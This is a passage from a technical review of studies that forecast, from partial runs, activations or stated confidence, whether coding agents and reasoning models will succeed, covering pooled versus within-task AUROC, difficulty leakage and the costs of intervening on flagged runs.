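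In the Qwen3-Coder runs, by contrast, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two turns to twenty, while the pooled AUROC was between 0.660 and 0.672. There were 38,576 same-task pairs, so a lack of data doesn't explain this result. The two collections used different classifier inputs, but using the same eight inputs for both changed the SWE-agent results by at most 0.035.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that runs of the same task diverge within the first few percent of their tokens (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026). Apparently, either most of these early differences have little to do with whether the run will succeed, or the classifiers can't tell which ones matter.

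### Looking inside the acting model

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also looked for early signs of failure in the activations of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose weights are public. They replayed each run token for token through the model that had produced it, stopping after one, three, five or ten turns. They trained a separate linear probe for each of four layers, using the layer's 2,048 activation values at the last token.

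The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of turn and layer, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Probes on the activations could also identify the repository almost perfectly and estimate the length of the run very accurately. Both are useful for a pooled score. Three simple measures of how far the Laguna run had progressed gave a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at all four checkpoints, by 0.029 to 0.093. Their within-task AUROC, though, was only 0.502 to 0.503.

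A faulty test could also produce weak results, so the researchers ran controls. The probe scored 1.000 when they added an input that encoded the outcome, and near 0.5 with random noise or shuffled labels. The Laguna test had 142 tasks with both successes and failures, enough to detect an AUROC of about 0.554 with 80% probability. Its weak results make a strong early signal unlikely, but the test could easily miss an AUROC of 0.53. A nonlinear probe might also find more signal.

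### Published forecasters and the run-length leak

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also applied EarlyEval's released features to the Qwen3-Coder runs, in case their own classifiers were worse than published ones. Before the agent did anything, the pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 and the within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500. After one step, the within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 across 14 variants. At the end of the run it was still below 0.58, while the pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

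This doesn't refute EarlyEval's results. EarlyEval is meant to estimate an agent's score on a benchmark, and recognising which tasks the agent will fail is a good way to do that. But the results give no reason to expect that EarlyEval could identify which of two attempts at the same task an operator should stop.

The researchers also rebuilt Automata, a forecaster by Cho and colleagues that represents a run as a series of transitions between types of activity. Cho and colleagues had reported a pooled AUROC of 0.799 on complete SWE-agent runs, and the rebuilt version reached 0.806. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

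Automata's partial-run tests also revealed each run's final length to the forecaster, because they placed checkpoints at a fraction of that length, such as 25%. At that checkpoint, the forecaster gets 5 turns of a 20-turn run and 20 turns of an 80-turn run, so multiplying the number of visible turns by four gives the final length. If failed runs tend to be longer, the forecaster can use the length to predict failure, but a real monitor wouldn't have that information during the run.

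Automata's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint and 0.566 at a fixed checkpoint with a similar number of turns. Final length alone gave 0.614, so most of the 25% checkpoint's apparent advantage probably came from leaking the run's final length. Checkpoints at a fixed number of turns or tokens avoid this leak.

### Do stronger models fail less visibly?

The acting model may explain why the Llama runs contain an early signal and the Qwen3-Coder runs don't. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC falls as capability rises (correlation −0.66, p = 0.004). It is 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern among models from the same family. After ten turns, the AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

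One possible reason is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, for example by repeating a command that doesn't work. A strong agent may write a sensible fix, run its own tests and miss one requirement, so that its failed run looks much like a successful one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a similar difference between types of task in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. They asked agents for their confidence at the end of a run. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where failing agents usually run out of steps, stated confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was 0.72 in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and failed runs show no obvious problems. This supports the idea that visible failures are easier to forecast, but it doesn't show that stronger models have fewer visible failures.

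The capability trend is an association. The 17 models also differ in many other ways, including how much they write and how many steps they take. The tasks counted also differ between models, because only tasks with mixed results count. A weak model has mixed results mostly on easy tasks, and a strong model mostly on hard ones, so part of the trend could come from the tasks.

The figures for individual models are also rough. LiveClawBench has three runs for each combination of model and task, and the 500 combinations with mixed results provide only 1,000 pairs, or about 59 per model on average. With so few pairs, random guessing would typically give an AUROC about 0.08 away from 0.5. The weakest model's 0.83 is far outside that range, but the 0.44 is within it, so the 0.44 doesn't show that the forecasts for that model were worse than guessing.

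*Last Step Matters* found no clear trend among five newer models when it used the agents' own confidence. Kimi K2.6, the model with the highest success rate, had an AUROC of 0.67 halfway through its runs, while the other four had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.59. These figures pool different tasks, so they don't directly contradict the LiveClawBench result, but they are a reason not to assume it holds generally.

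If the trend holds, results from old models are a poor guide to new ones. The study's best evidence of an early signal comes from SWE-agent runs by Llama 3 models, which are far weaker than current agents.

### Different models on the same issue

Many benchmarks have runs from several models but only one attempt per model per task. Forecasters can still compare runs of the same task, but a difference between two runs may come from the models. Shi and Assunção (2026) examined this in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, using seven recent models that each attempted the SWE-bench Verified issues once.

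Their main forecasters were simple classifiers based on word frequencies in the agent's thoughts, commands and tool outputs. The inputs did not include the issue text or the model's name. After 20 steps, 2,840 runs were still going. The table compares the forecasters with predictors that don't use any information about what the agent did.

| Predictor | Pooled | Same issue | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
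|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model identity | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Last 8 steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| All steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

Issue difficulty is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and model identity is the model's failure rate on other issues. When two models attempted the same issue and only one succeeded, model identity correctly predicted which one 72% of the time. The classifiers, which read the runs, were right only 60% to 61% of the time.

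The last two columns suggest that the classifiers had learned to recognise weaker models from their text and predict that they would fail. If the classifiers had detected problems in the run, they should have scored above 0.5 regardless of which model failed. But when the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, they were right less than 42% of the time.

So a same-issue AUROC of 0.61 from different models can't be compared with the 0.599 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured after ten turns of SWE-agent runs. They compared runs from the same model, so a predictor that identifies only the model scores 0.5 on their data, whereas it scores 0.724 on Shi and Assunção's.

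Shi and Assunção then tested whether data from the run improves predictions based on issue difficulty and model identity. They tried 18 configurations, including versions of a fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. In every one, the change in pooled AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, within a preset margin of 0.02. For the classifier that read all the steps, the change was −0.001.

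But one attempt per model can't show how much individual runs vary. Shi and Assunção measured this with repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 issues. Issue difficulty explained 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. So a model's result on an issue often changes from run to run, at least for these older models. Some of that 42% may come from chance events late in the run, which no early forecast could predict.

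### When an agent's own confidence becomes useful

*Last Step Matters* tracked confidence throughout each run, mainly on web research tasks. Five models attempted each task eight times and stated their confidence at every step. The researchers also measured the probability the models gave to the words they wrote. Halfway through the run, none of these signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. The AUROC for stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the final step.

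The early confidence question may have been partly responsible for this pattern, because in the main experiment it asked whether the current step would find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. The researchers therefore tested one of the models with two other versions that asked about the final answer, and found the same pattern.

They attribute the late jump to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change, such as dropping one search approach for another, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent may be very confident about a lead that it later abandons, or doubtful just before it finds a better one.

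To separate this from task difficulty, they sorted the questions by how many of GLM-4.7's eight attempts at each one succeeded. The table shows the AUROC of its confidence before and after the last change of direction.

| Successful attempts | One step before | Five steps after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Confidence becomes informative in all three groups, so it must reflect more than the broad difficulty of the question. The groups still mix questions with somewhat different success rates, so this test controls for difficulty less strictly than comparing attempts at a single question would. A live monitor can't use the last change of direction as a checkpoint, because that change can only be identified once the run has ended.

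*Last Step Matters* measures progress as a fraction of a run's final length and pools different tasks when calculating AUROC. Both choices tend to make early forecasts look better, so they don't undermine the finding that early confidence is weak, but they may inflate the paper's positive results. On TerminalBench, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through the run. The researchers suggest this is because coding agents change direction less often, as their actions alter files and constrain what they can do next. That may be right, but some of the advantage on TerminalBench could come from recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs.

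The same caution applies to their test of an outside forecaster, in which GLM-5.1 read partial runs by GLM-4.7 and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the run, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.933 compared with 0.806. Failed searches may be a sign that a run is going badly, but they are also more common on hard questions.

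### Later signals and better forecasters

Most of these forecasters are simple and forecast early, which is the strongest objection to a pessimistic reading. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both points on 147,002 runs in four combinations of model and scaffold. The study isn't fully independent, because it shares an author with the work by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues and reuses the Qwen3-Coder runs.

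The forecaster was a 0.6-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens of the Qwen3-Coder runs, its within-task AUROC was still at chance level, 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). By then, 88% of the agents had run a test and 33% had edited code. The forecaster did no better on tasks that the agent usually solves, where a failure might more often come from an early mistake. It could read at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so it saw only part of the run.

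A simpler classifier found a small signal later in the same runs. Its within-task AUROC was 0.52 after 30,000 tokens, 0.54 after 40,000 and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. At the end of the run, the overlap between the agent's edits and the correct fix separated successes from failures only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.62. In the other three combinations, prediction was no better than chance up to 40,000 tokens.

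Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. They also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter forecaster on matched attempts at the same issue, but gave it extra information during training by replaying each run and measuring how many of the previously failing tests passed after each edit. The forecaster learned to estimate this progress from the text as well as to predict the final result. It raised no alarms in the first 20 steps, when other studies found the least signal.

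The forecaster was trained only on Qwen3.6-27B's runs, but it also worked for three other acting models. With thresholds set to stop about 5% of successful runs, it caught 31% of failures by Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 20% for step count alone. It caught 27% compared with 21% for Gemma 4 31B, and 23% compared with 18% for Gemini 3 Flash. For Qwen3.5-9B, both methods caught 35%.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the forecaster's input. At a threshold that stopped 15% of successful Qwen3.6-27B runs, the forecaster caught 58% of failures with the full input, 49% without the issue text and 45% without the recent steps. The recent steps clearly help, but these figures combine runs on different issues, and an agent's actions also reflect how hard its issue is. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the recent steps would help the forecaster tell failing attempts from successful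 ones on the same issue.

Finished runs contain more information than partial ones. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' study, a forecast for SWE-bench Verified based on the model's record on similar tasks had a pooled AUROC of 0.60 to 0.73 across four acting models. After the run, a forecast that also used the agent's assessment of its work had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85. Some of that gain may come from a better estimate of difficulty, but it is large enough to suggest that a forecaster can learn a good deal about the quality of the work once it is complete.

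### The value of recognising hard tasks

Difficulty forecasts can help an operator decide, before a run starts, whether to use a stronger model, allow more attempts or give the task to a person. In a replay of recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that using difficulty to choose which tasks to attempt worked much better than stopping runs early.

Tasks that are hard for one model also tend to be hard for another. For the two models that attempted the same 500 tasks ten times each, per-task success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Srinivasan and colleagues found a weaker rank correlation of 0.67 when the same Qwen3.5 model worked in two different scaffolds. An operator can therefore use one agent's results to make a reasonable guess about which tasks will be hard for another.

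If no agent has tried a task, the forecast has to come from the task itself. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) combined task features with estimates of each agent's ability and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new SWE-bench Verified tasks. With only the problem statement, they reached 0.786. Both scores are close to those of many forecasters that read the run.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026) show in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that a predictor's AUROC for individual results can stay high even when its difficulty estimates are poor. One likely reason is that the data include strong and weak agents, so a predictor can rank many results correctly just by knowing which agent made the attempt. They recommend also checking whether the predictor puts the tasks in the right order of difficulty.

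## Mathematical reasoning traces: what the first part reveals

A reasoning model works through a problem in text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Several papers report that a probe can predict from an early part of the trace whether the answer will be right. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* lists published AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases from only the first four tokens. The 0.79 is an early forecast, made from the first reasoning step, but one probe that scored above 0.9 read the activations at points where the model had already written down a possible answer.

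### An early signal in the activations

Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, treat a trace as a curve through space. Each time the model writes a token, one of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which they use as the next point on the curve. They had three sizes of Qwen2.5 answer 86 questions from MATH500, three times each, and reduced every point to 15 coordinates. They described the visible part of each curve by its average position, spread, first point, last point, average velocity, average speed and variation in speed.

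A simple classifier made forecasts from these measurements. All attempts at the same question went into the same set, either training or test, so the classifier was tested only on questions that were not in the training data. The table shows its AUROC for forecasts based on the first 20% of the trace and on the first 64 tokens.

| Acting model | First 20% | First 64 tokens | Easy or hard label alone |
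|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's success rates. Half of the questions were from the benchmark's easiest level and half from its hardest, so a predictor could do well by knowing only a question's level. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 124 of the 186 successes were on easy questions and 67 of the 72 failures were on hard ones. With half credit for ties, the AUROC of the difficulty level alone is the average of those two shares, or 0.80.

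For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the label does better than the activations. For the other two, the activations lead by 0.04 to 0.10. That lead could come from signs of how the attempt is going or from smaller differences in difficulty within each half. The activations do contain information about difficulty, because Masoomi and colleagues could use them to tell easy questions from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 after 20% of the trace. Most questions had only successes or only failures in their three attempts, so the data can't show how well the classifier ranks attempts at the same question.

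### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

Researchers often look for breakthroughs in a trace by cutting it at many points and sampling rollouts from each. They look for a sudden rise in the success rate, which can mark the point where the model found the key idea but can also result from the rollouts' token limit. If a solution takes 3,000 tokens and each rollout is limited to 1,000, rollouts from the start will fail and rollouts from token 2,000 will succeed, even if the model had no new idea there.

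Bulut added a restart control to separate these two explanations:

1. The model writes one trace of up to 16,384 tokens for each problem.
2. From cuts between 16 and 8,192 tokens into the trace, the same model writes four continuations, each with up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning.
3. The model also attempts the problem from scratch, four times at each of four limits between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens.
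4. The success rate from a prefix of t tokens is compared with the success rate of fresh attempts that have the same total:

advantage(t) = p(t) − R(t + 1,024)

Here p is the success rate of the continuations and R is the success rate of the fresh attempts, with values between the measured limits interpolated. If three of four continuations from token 3,072 succeed and one of four fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens succeeds, the advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

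The experiment used 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, for 178 problem-model pairs. Only one pair had a prefix whose value fresh computation could not replace. A pair met this standard if the success rate from the prefix was at least 75%, the advantage was at least 0.5, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens succeeded less than 75% of the time.

Such prefixes may be more common than 1 in 178 suggests, because only 51 of the 178 pairs could easily have shown a later breakthrough. In 84 of the others, the model never succeeded reliably under these limits, and in the remaining 43 it already succeeded reliably from the first 16 tokens.

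Continuing was still better than restarting with the same total compute. Bulut examined 13 Ministral pairs whose continuations became reliable only at the last cut. Nine of them allowed an exact comparison, and continuing did better in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31.

Both results can be true because a prefix can save tokens without making a new solution possible. Suppose a model has written 3,072 tokens and succeeds in 75% of continuations with 1,024 more. Fresh attempts succeed 45% of the time with 4,096 tokens and 75% with 8,192. Continuing then succeeds more often than starting over with the same total number of tokens, but a fresh attempt with twice as many does just as well. In the real data, fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13 pairs. The 9 out of 9 result probably overstates the benefit of continuing, because Bulut chose these pairs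 for their successful continuations and four fresh attempts give only a rough success rate.

The fresh attempts also show how much a forecast depends on the token limit. Among the newer problems that a model could not solve almost immediately, Ministral solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192. Gemma solved 10% to 12% at every limit. Even with the same prefix, a forecaster that doesn't know the limit could therefore be badly wrong about Ministral.

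Some prefixes can lead to either success or failure. Bulut sampled four more continuations at each of 148 cuts where one to three of the original four had succeeded. In 58% of cases, the four new continuations also included both successes and failures. Even a perfect forecaster could not be confident about a prefix whose true chance of success is close to one half.

### Predicting the result from the question alone

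Bulut then tested whether the first 512 tokens of a trace improve a forecast based only on the question and the model's identity. The baseline forecast used the problem's official difficulty level, topic, and simple counts of features such as characters and equations. The fuller forecast added 15 measurements of the early trace, including how uncertain the model was about each next token and how much its activations changed. Bulut fixed the method and the criterion for success before testing the method on held-out problems.

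The AUROC was 0.83 from the question alone and 0.85 with the early signals. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so there was no clear improvement. A large benefit is still possible, because the upper end of the interval would raise the AUROC from 0.83 to almost 1.00.

The interval is wide because the test had only 33 runs, on 17 problems. For Gemma, the question-only forecast ranked all 16 runs perfectly, so the early signals could not improve the ranking. For Ministral, the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76, but with only 17 runs this could easily be chance.

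A much larger public collection, with 192,315 traces by DeepSeek-R1 on 91,573 problems, shows how well difficulty alone can predict success. Bulut scored each trace by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without reading the trace or the question. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. These scores predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, well within the range that papers report for probes.

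The same method reached 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions that Llama-3.3-70B had attempted 256 times each. Like the difficulty oracle for coding agents, the method is a baseline for comparison rather than a usable forecaster. But it shows that a probe could score 0.87 without detecting anything about the attempt in progress.

### The same probe within one problem

To compare attempts at the same problem, Bulut used another public collection, in which R1-Qwen-7B had attempted 128 MATH problems 256 times each. Bulut fed the saved traces back through the model and trained a probe on the activations at the four latest tokens. The probe followed the design of a 2025 paper by Joey David, which reported an AUROC of 0.84 from the first four tokens. The table shows the probe's pooled AUROC and its within-problem AUROC, averaged over the 22 problems with enough successes and failures.

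| Tokens seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the probe reproduced the published result when it compared different problems, but it was no better than guessing within a problem. The 95% interval for the within-problem average was 0.466 to 0.527. A different weighting of the problems gave an upper limit of 0.562. These intervals are much narrower than those from the test with 33 runs, so a strong average within-problem signal is unlikely, at least for this model and this kind of probe.

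The pooled AUROC also fell as the model wrote more, though we would expect it to rise if the probe were tracking the model's progress. The sample of runs hardly changed, so changes in the sample can't explain the fall. Bulut suggests that the activations at the latest tokens carry information about the question just after the model reads it, and that this information fades as the model writes.

A probe trained on different problems might learn how hard each problem is and miss a weaker signal about whether an individual attempt will succeed. To test this, after seeing the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations and trained the probe again. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

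Separate probes for each of the 22 problems predicted success well on three of them, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after only four tokens. On two of these three, failed attempts were only a sixth to a quarter as long as successful ones, because the model had answered with little or no reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. For this model, then, probes can detect an occasional failure on a problem it usually solves from the first few tokens, but not the much more common failures on hard problems. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in coding agents and did not find it.

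*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted every question 32 times, and a probe read the activations about 15% of the way through each trace. The probe's average AUROC across questions was 0.68 on grade-school problems, 0.66 on MATH and 0.72 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52 within a question. The clearest exception was R1-Llama-8B on the grade-school problems, where the AUROC was 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them.

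He et al. then trained a separate probe for each phase of the trace to rank successful attempts above failed attempts at the same question. The ranking generally improved in later phases. In the last phase, the within-question AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.94, but by then the model was about to state its answer.

They also used what the probes had learned to change the activations while Llama-3.1-8B was working. A change in the first phase raised its accuracy on the grade-school problems from 79.3% to 83.3%, while a change in either of the last two phases made no difference. An early change has more of the reasoning left to affect, so early activations can affect the result even when they predict it poorly.

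### Does the model know more than an outside reader?

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) compared a model's judgments of its own reasoning traces with those of a small network. They grouped the opening words of sentences into seven types. For example, "wait, let me" marks backtracking, "alternatively, perhaps" marks a hypothesis, and "so the answer" marks an inference. The network receives these labels in order but none of the mathematics.

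The traces came from 12 reasoning models working on 586 problems in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The network's within-problem AUROC was 0.605 from the first 10% of a trace, 0.664 from the first half and 0.701 from the whole trace. When the model that wrote the trace reread it and judged whether the answer was right, its AUROC was 0.512 with the whole trace and between 0.50 and 0.56 with only part of it, depending on the benchmark.

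But the runs on each problem came from all 12 models, so the network could score above 0.5 by recognising the stronger models, as Shi and Assunção's classifiers apparently did with coding agents. A related classifier, which also used the opening phrases, identified the model behind a trace 80% of the time. The network's score of 0.605 after 10% of a trace therefore doesn't contradict Bulut's results, which compare attempts by a single model.

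The comparison with self-judgment is also uneven. Lee and colleagues trained the network on graded traces but didn't train the models to judge their own. Each model also judged by its own standard, so differences in strictness between models could have lowered the AUROC for self-judgment.

The meaning of a move also depends on how hard the problem is. Hesitation is a warning sign on easy problems but has almost no predictive value on hard ones. On easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solved, the share of moves that pushed the solution forward exceeded the share of hesitant moves by 44 percentage points in correct traces and by only 7.5 in incorrect ones. This difference alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76. On hard problems, which fewer than a third of the models solved, the AUROC was 0.48, about chance.

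In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training both the model itself and another model as forecasters. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's answers to MMLU exam questions were right. The forecaster saw only the question in one version, and the question and complete answer in the other. The table gives the AUROCs.

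| Forecaster | Acting model | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen forecast Llama's results slightly better than Llama did from the question alone, and much better when it could see the answer. If Llama had useful private knowledge of its own ability, it should have been the better forecaster of its own results. Qwen also forecast its own results better than Llama did, but this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge because Qwen was the better forecaster for both models. Qwen also answered more of the exam questions correctly, which probably helped it spot Llama's mistakes.

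The pattern was similar without training. Among five smaller models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but its AUROC was lower for its own answers (0.794) than for any other model's (0.819 to 0.844).

Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a single forecaster, based on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. It also worked for two models absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 and its calibration error 0.017 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.877 and 0.029 for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters as the forecaster. Each AUROC was at least as high as that of forecasters trained specifically on that model.

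New questions were a bigger problem for the forecaster than new models were. When it moved from MMLU to a set of trivia questions, its calibration error was 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

These errors are much smaller than most of those Park and colleagues found, but the task is also easier. The forecaster reads a complete answer, often to a question it can answer correctly itself. The AUROCs are also pooled over different questions. The results are good evidence that a model has no special advantage in judging its own finished answers, but they don't test forecasts from partial traces.

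### A settled answer may still be wrong

A model may settle on an answer long before it stops reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured this by interrupting a trace after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They ignored changes that the model soon reversed. Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases.

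The results behind that average varied widely by task. When the model had to choose a software tool, its answer stayed the same throughout in 98% of cases, even when brief changes were counted. On mathematics problems, its answer stayed the same in only 19% of cases, or 24% when brief changes were ignored. So in most mathematics runs, the first forced answer was not the final one. But the model wrote an average of 847 tokens, about 43% of its reasoning, after its last change of answer.

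An observer can know that an answer has settled without knowing whether it is right. Datta and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The forced answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions, but accuracy was only 5.2%. Even if every correct answer was among the unchanging ones, about 87% of those were wrong.

The probe predicts whether the model's current answer matches its final one, so it should give a high score to a wrong answer that the model will keep. Using the probe to stop Qwen3-4B early on the mathematics problems still saved 41% of its reasoning tokens and lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points. But an overseer who needs to know whether the answer is right would need a different forecast.

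The reverse can also happen, as He and colleagues found when they forced two models to answer 128 times from each of several points in a trace. Near the start, almost none of these answers were right, yet a classifier using the activations at the same points could predict fairly well whether the full trace would end in a correct answer. The model had not yet worked out an answer at those points, so the classifier's predictions were probably based on which questions the model could solve.

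## Stopping or correcting a run because of a forecast

Software that acts on accurate forecasts of failure can still make an agent worse, because it also disrupts runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *The Intervention Paradox* with a forecaster built on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on the final results of agents' runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.936 on steps from tasks that were not in its training data.

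The agents used three acting models. When the forecaster put the chance of failure above 60%, the software intervened, up to three times per run. One version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, while the other left the action in place and added a warning that the run might fail. Both versions were tested with raw and with recalibrated forecasts, which made four variants. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without intervention and the range of that percentage across the four variants. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and other tools.

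| Acting model | HotPotQA, alone | With intervention | GAIA, alone | With intervention | ALFWorld, alone | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

On HotPotQA, where the agents usually succeed, even the best variant lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by about 26 points. The only clear gain was on ALFWorld, where warnings based on raw forecasts raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as evidence that the warnings helped, but not of how much, because their ALFWorld test can reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more.

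### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

Both r and d depend on how often the forecaster raises an alarm and how the alarm affects the agent. Suppose a forecaster flags 80% of failing runs and 15% of succeeding ones, and an intervention rescues 20% of the flagged failures but spoils 50% of the flagged successes. Then r = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and d = 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The intervention lowers the success rate by 2.8 points if the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and raises it by 11.3 points if the agent fails 80%. The break-even failure rate is 32%.

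Vasudev and colleagues also calculated what the success rate on HotPotQA would be if the software intervened only in runs that were going to fail. That rate gives r, and d then follows from the actual result. The table shows these values for the variant that undoes actions and uses recalibrated forecasts, with a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld in the last row.

| Acting model and benchmark | Failure rate (p) | r | d | Break-even failure rate | Change in points |
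|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotPotQA | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% | −2.3 |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% | −1.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 36% | 11% | 46% | 81% | −25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld pilot | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% | +4.7 |

MiniMax-M2.1 did so badly partly because the software interrupted it often. Recalibration reduced interventions by 71% for GLM-4.7, to 0.7 per task, but by only 3% for MiniMax-M2.1, to 2.7 per task. The share of MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

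In every HotPotQA run that was spoiled, the agent had the right answer within its first two steps when left alone. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen3-8B had the answer immediately, but an intervention made it start searching. The search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. An AUROC of 0.936 doesn't rule out such false alarms, because it pools steps from different tasks and from all stages of a run.

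Most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent solved 57.0% of tasks when left alone, 51.0% when the forecaster chose when to intervene, and 49.0% when the software intervened equally often but at random. Perfect forecasts would have added only 4.0 to 7.7 points across the three models. Running each task twice in full would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, but only if a perfect judge always picked the better result.

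Advice from a stronger model can also lower an agent's success rate. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 reads a coding agent's run and suggests corrections. The method raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the more capable Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the intervention, before deploying it. The operator uses the pilot to estimate p, r and d, and deploys the intervention only if p is safely above the break-even rate. In the ALFWorld pilot, the failure rate p was 89%, above the break-even rate of 82%, and the full test of 202 tasks confirmed that the intervention helped.

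Within the pilot, this rule is equivalent to checking whether the agent solved more tasks with the intervention than without it, since p·r is the share of tasks rescued and (1 − p)·d is the share spoiled. The break-even rate is useful beyond this comparison only if the failure rate later changes while r and d stay the same. A pilot of fifty tasks is enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, which would mean about 13 fewer tasks solved, but it can't distinguish a change of 2 or 3 percentage points, or about one task, from chance.

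### Stopping a run to save compute

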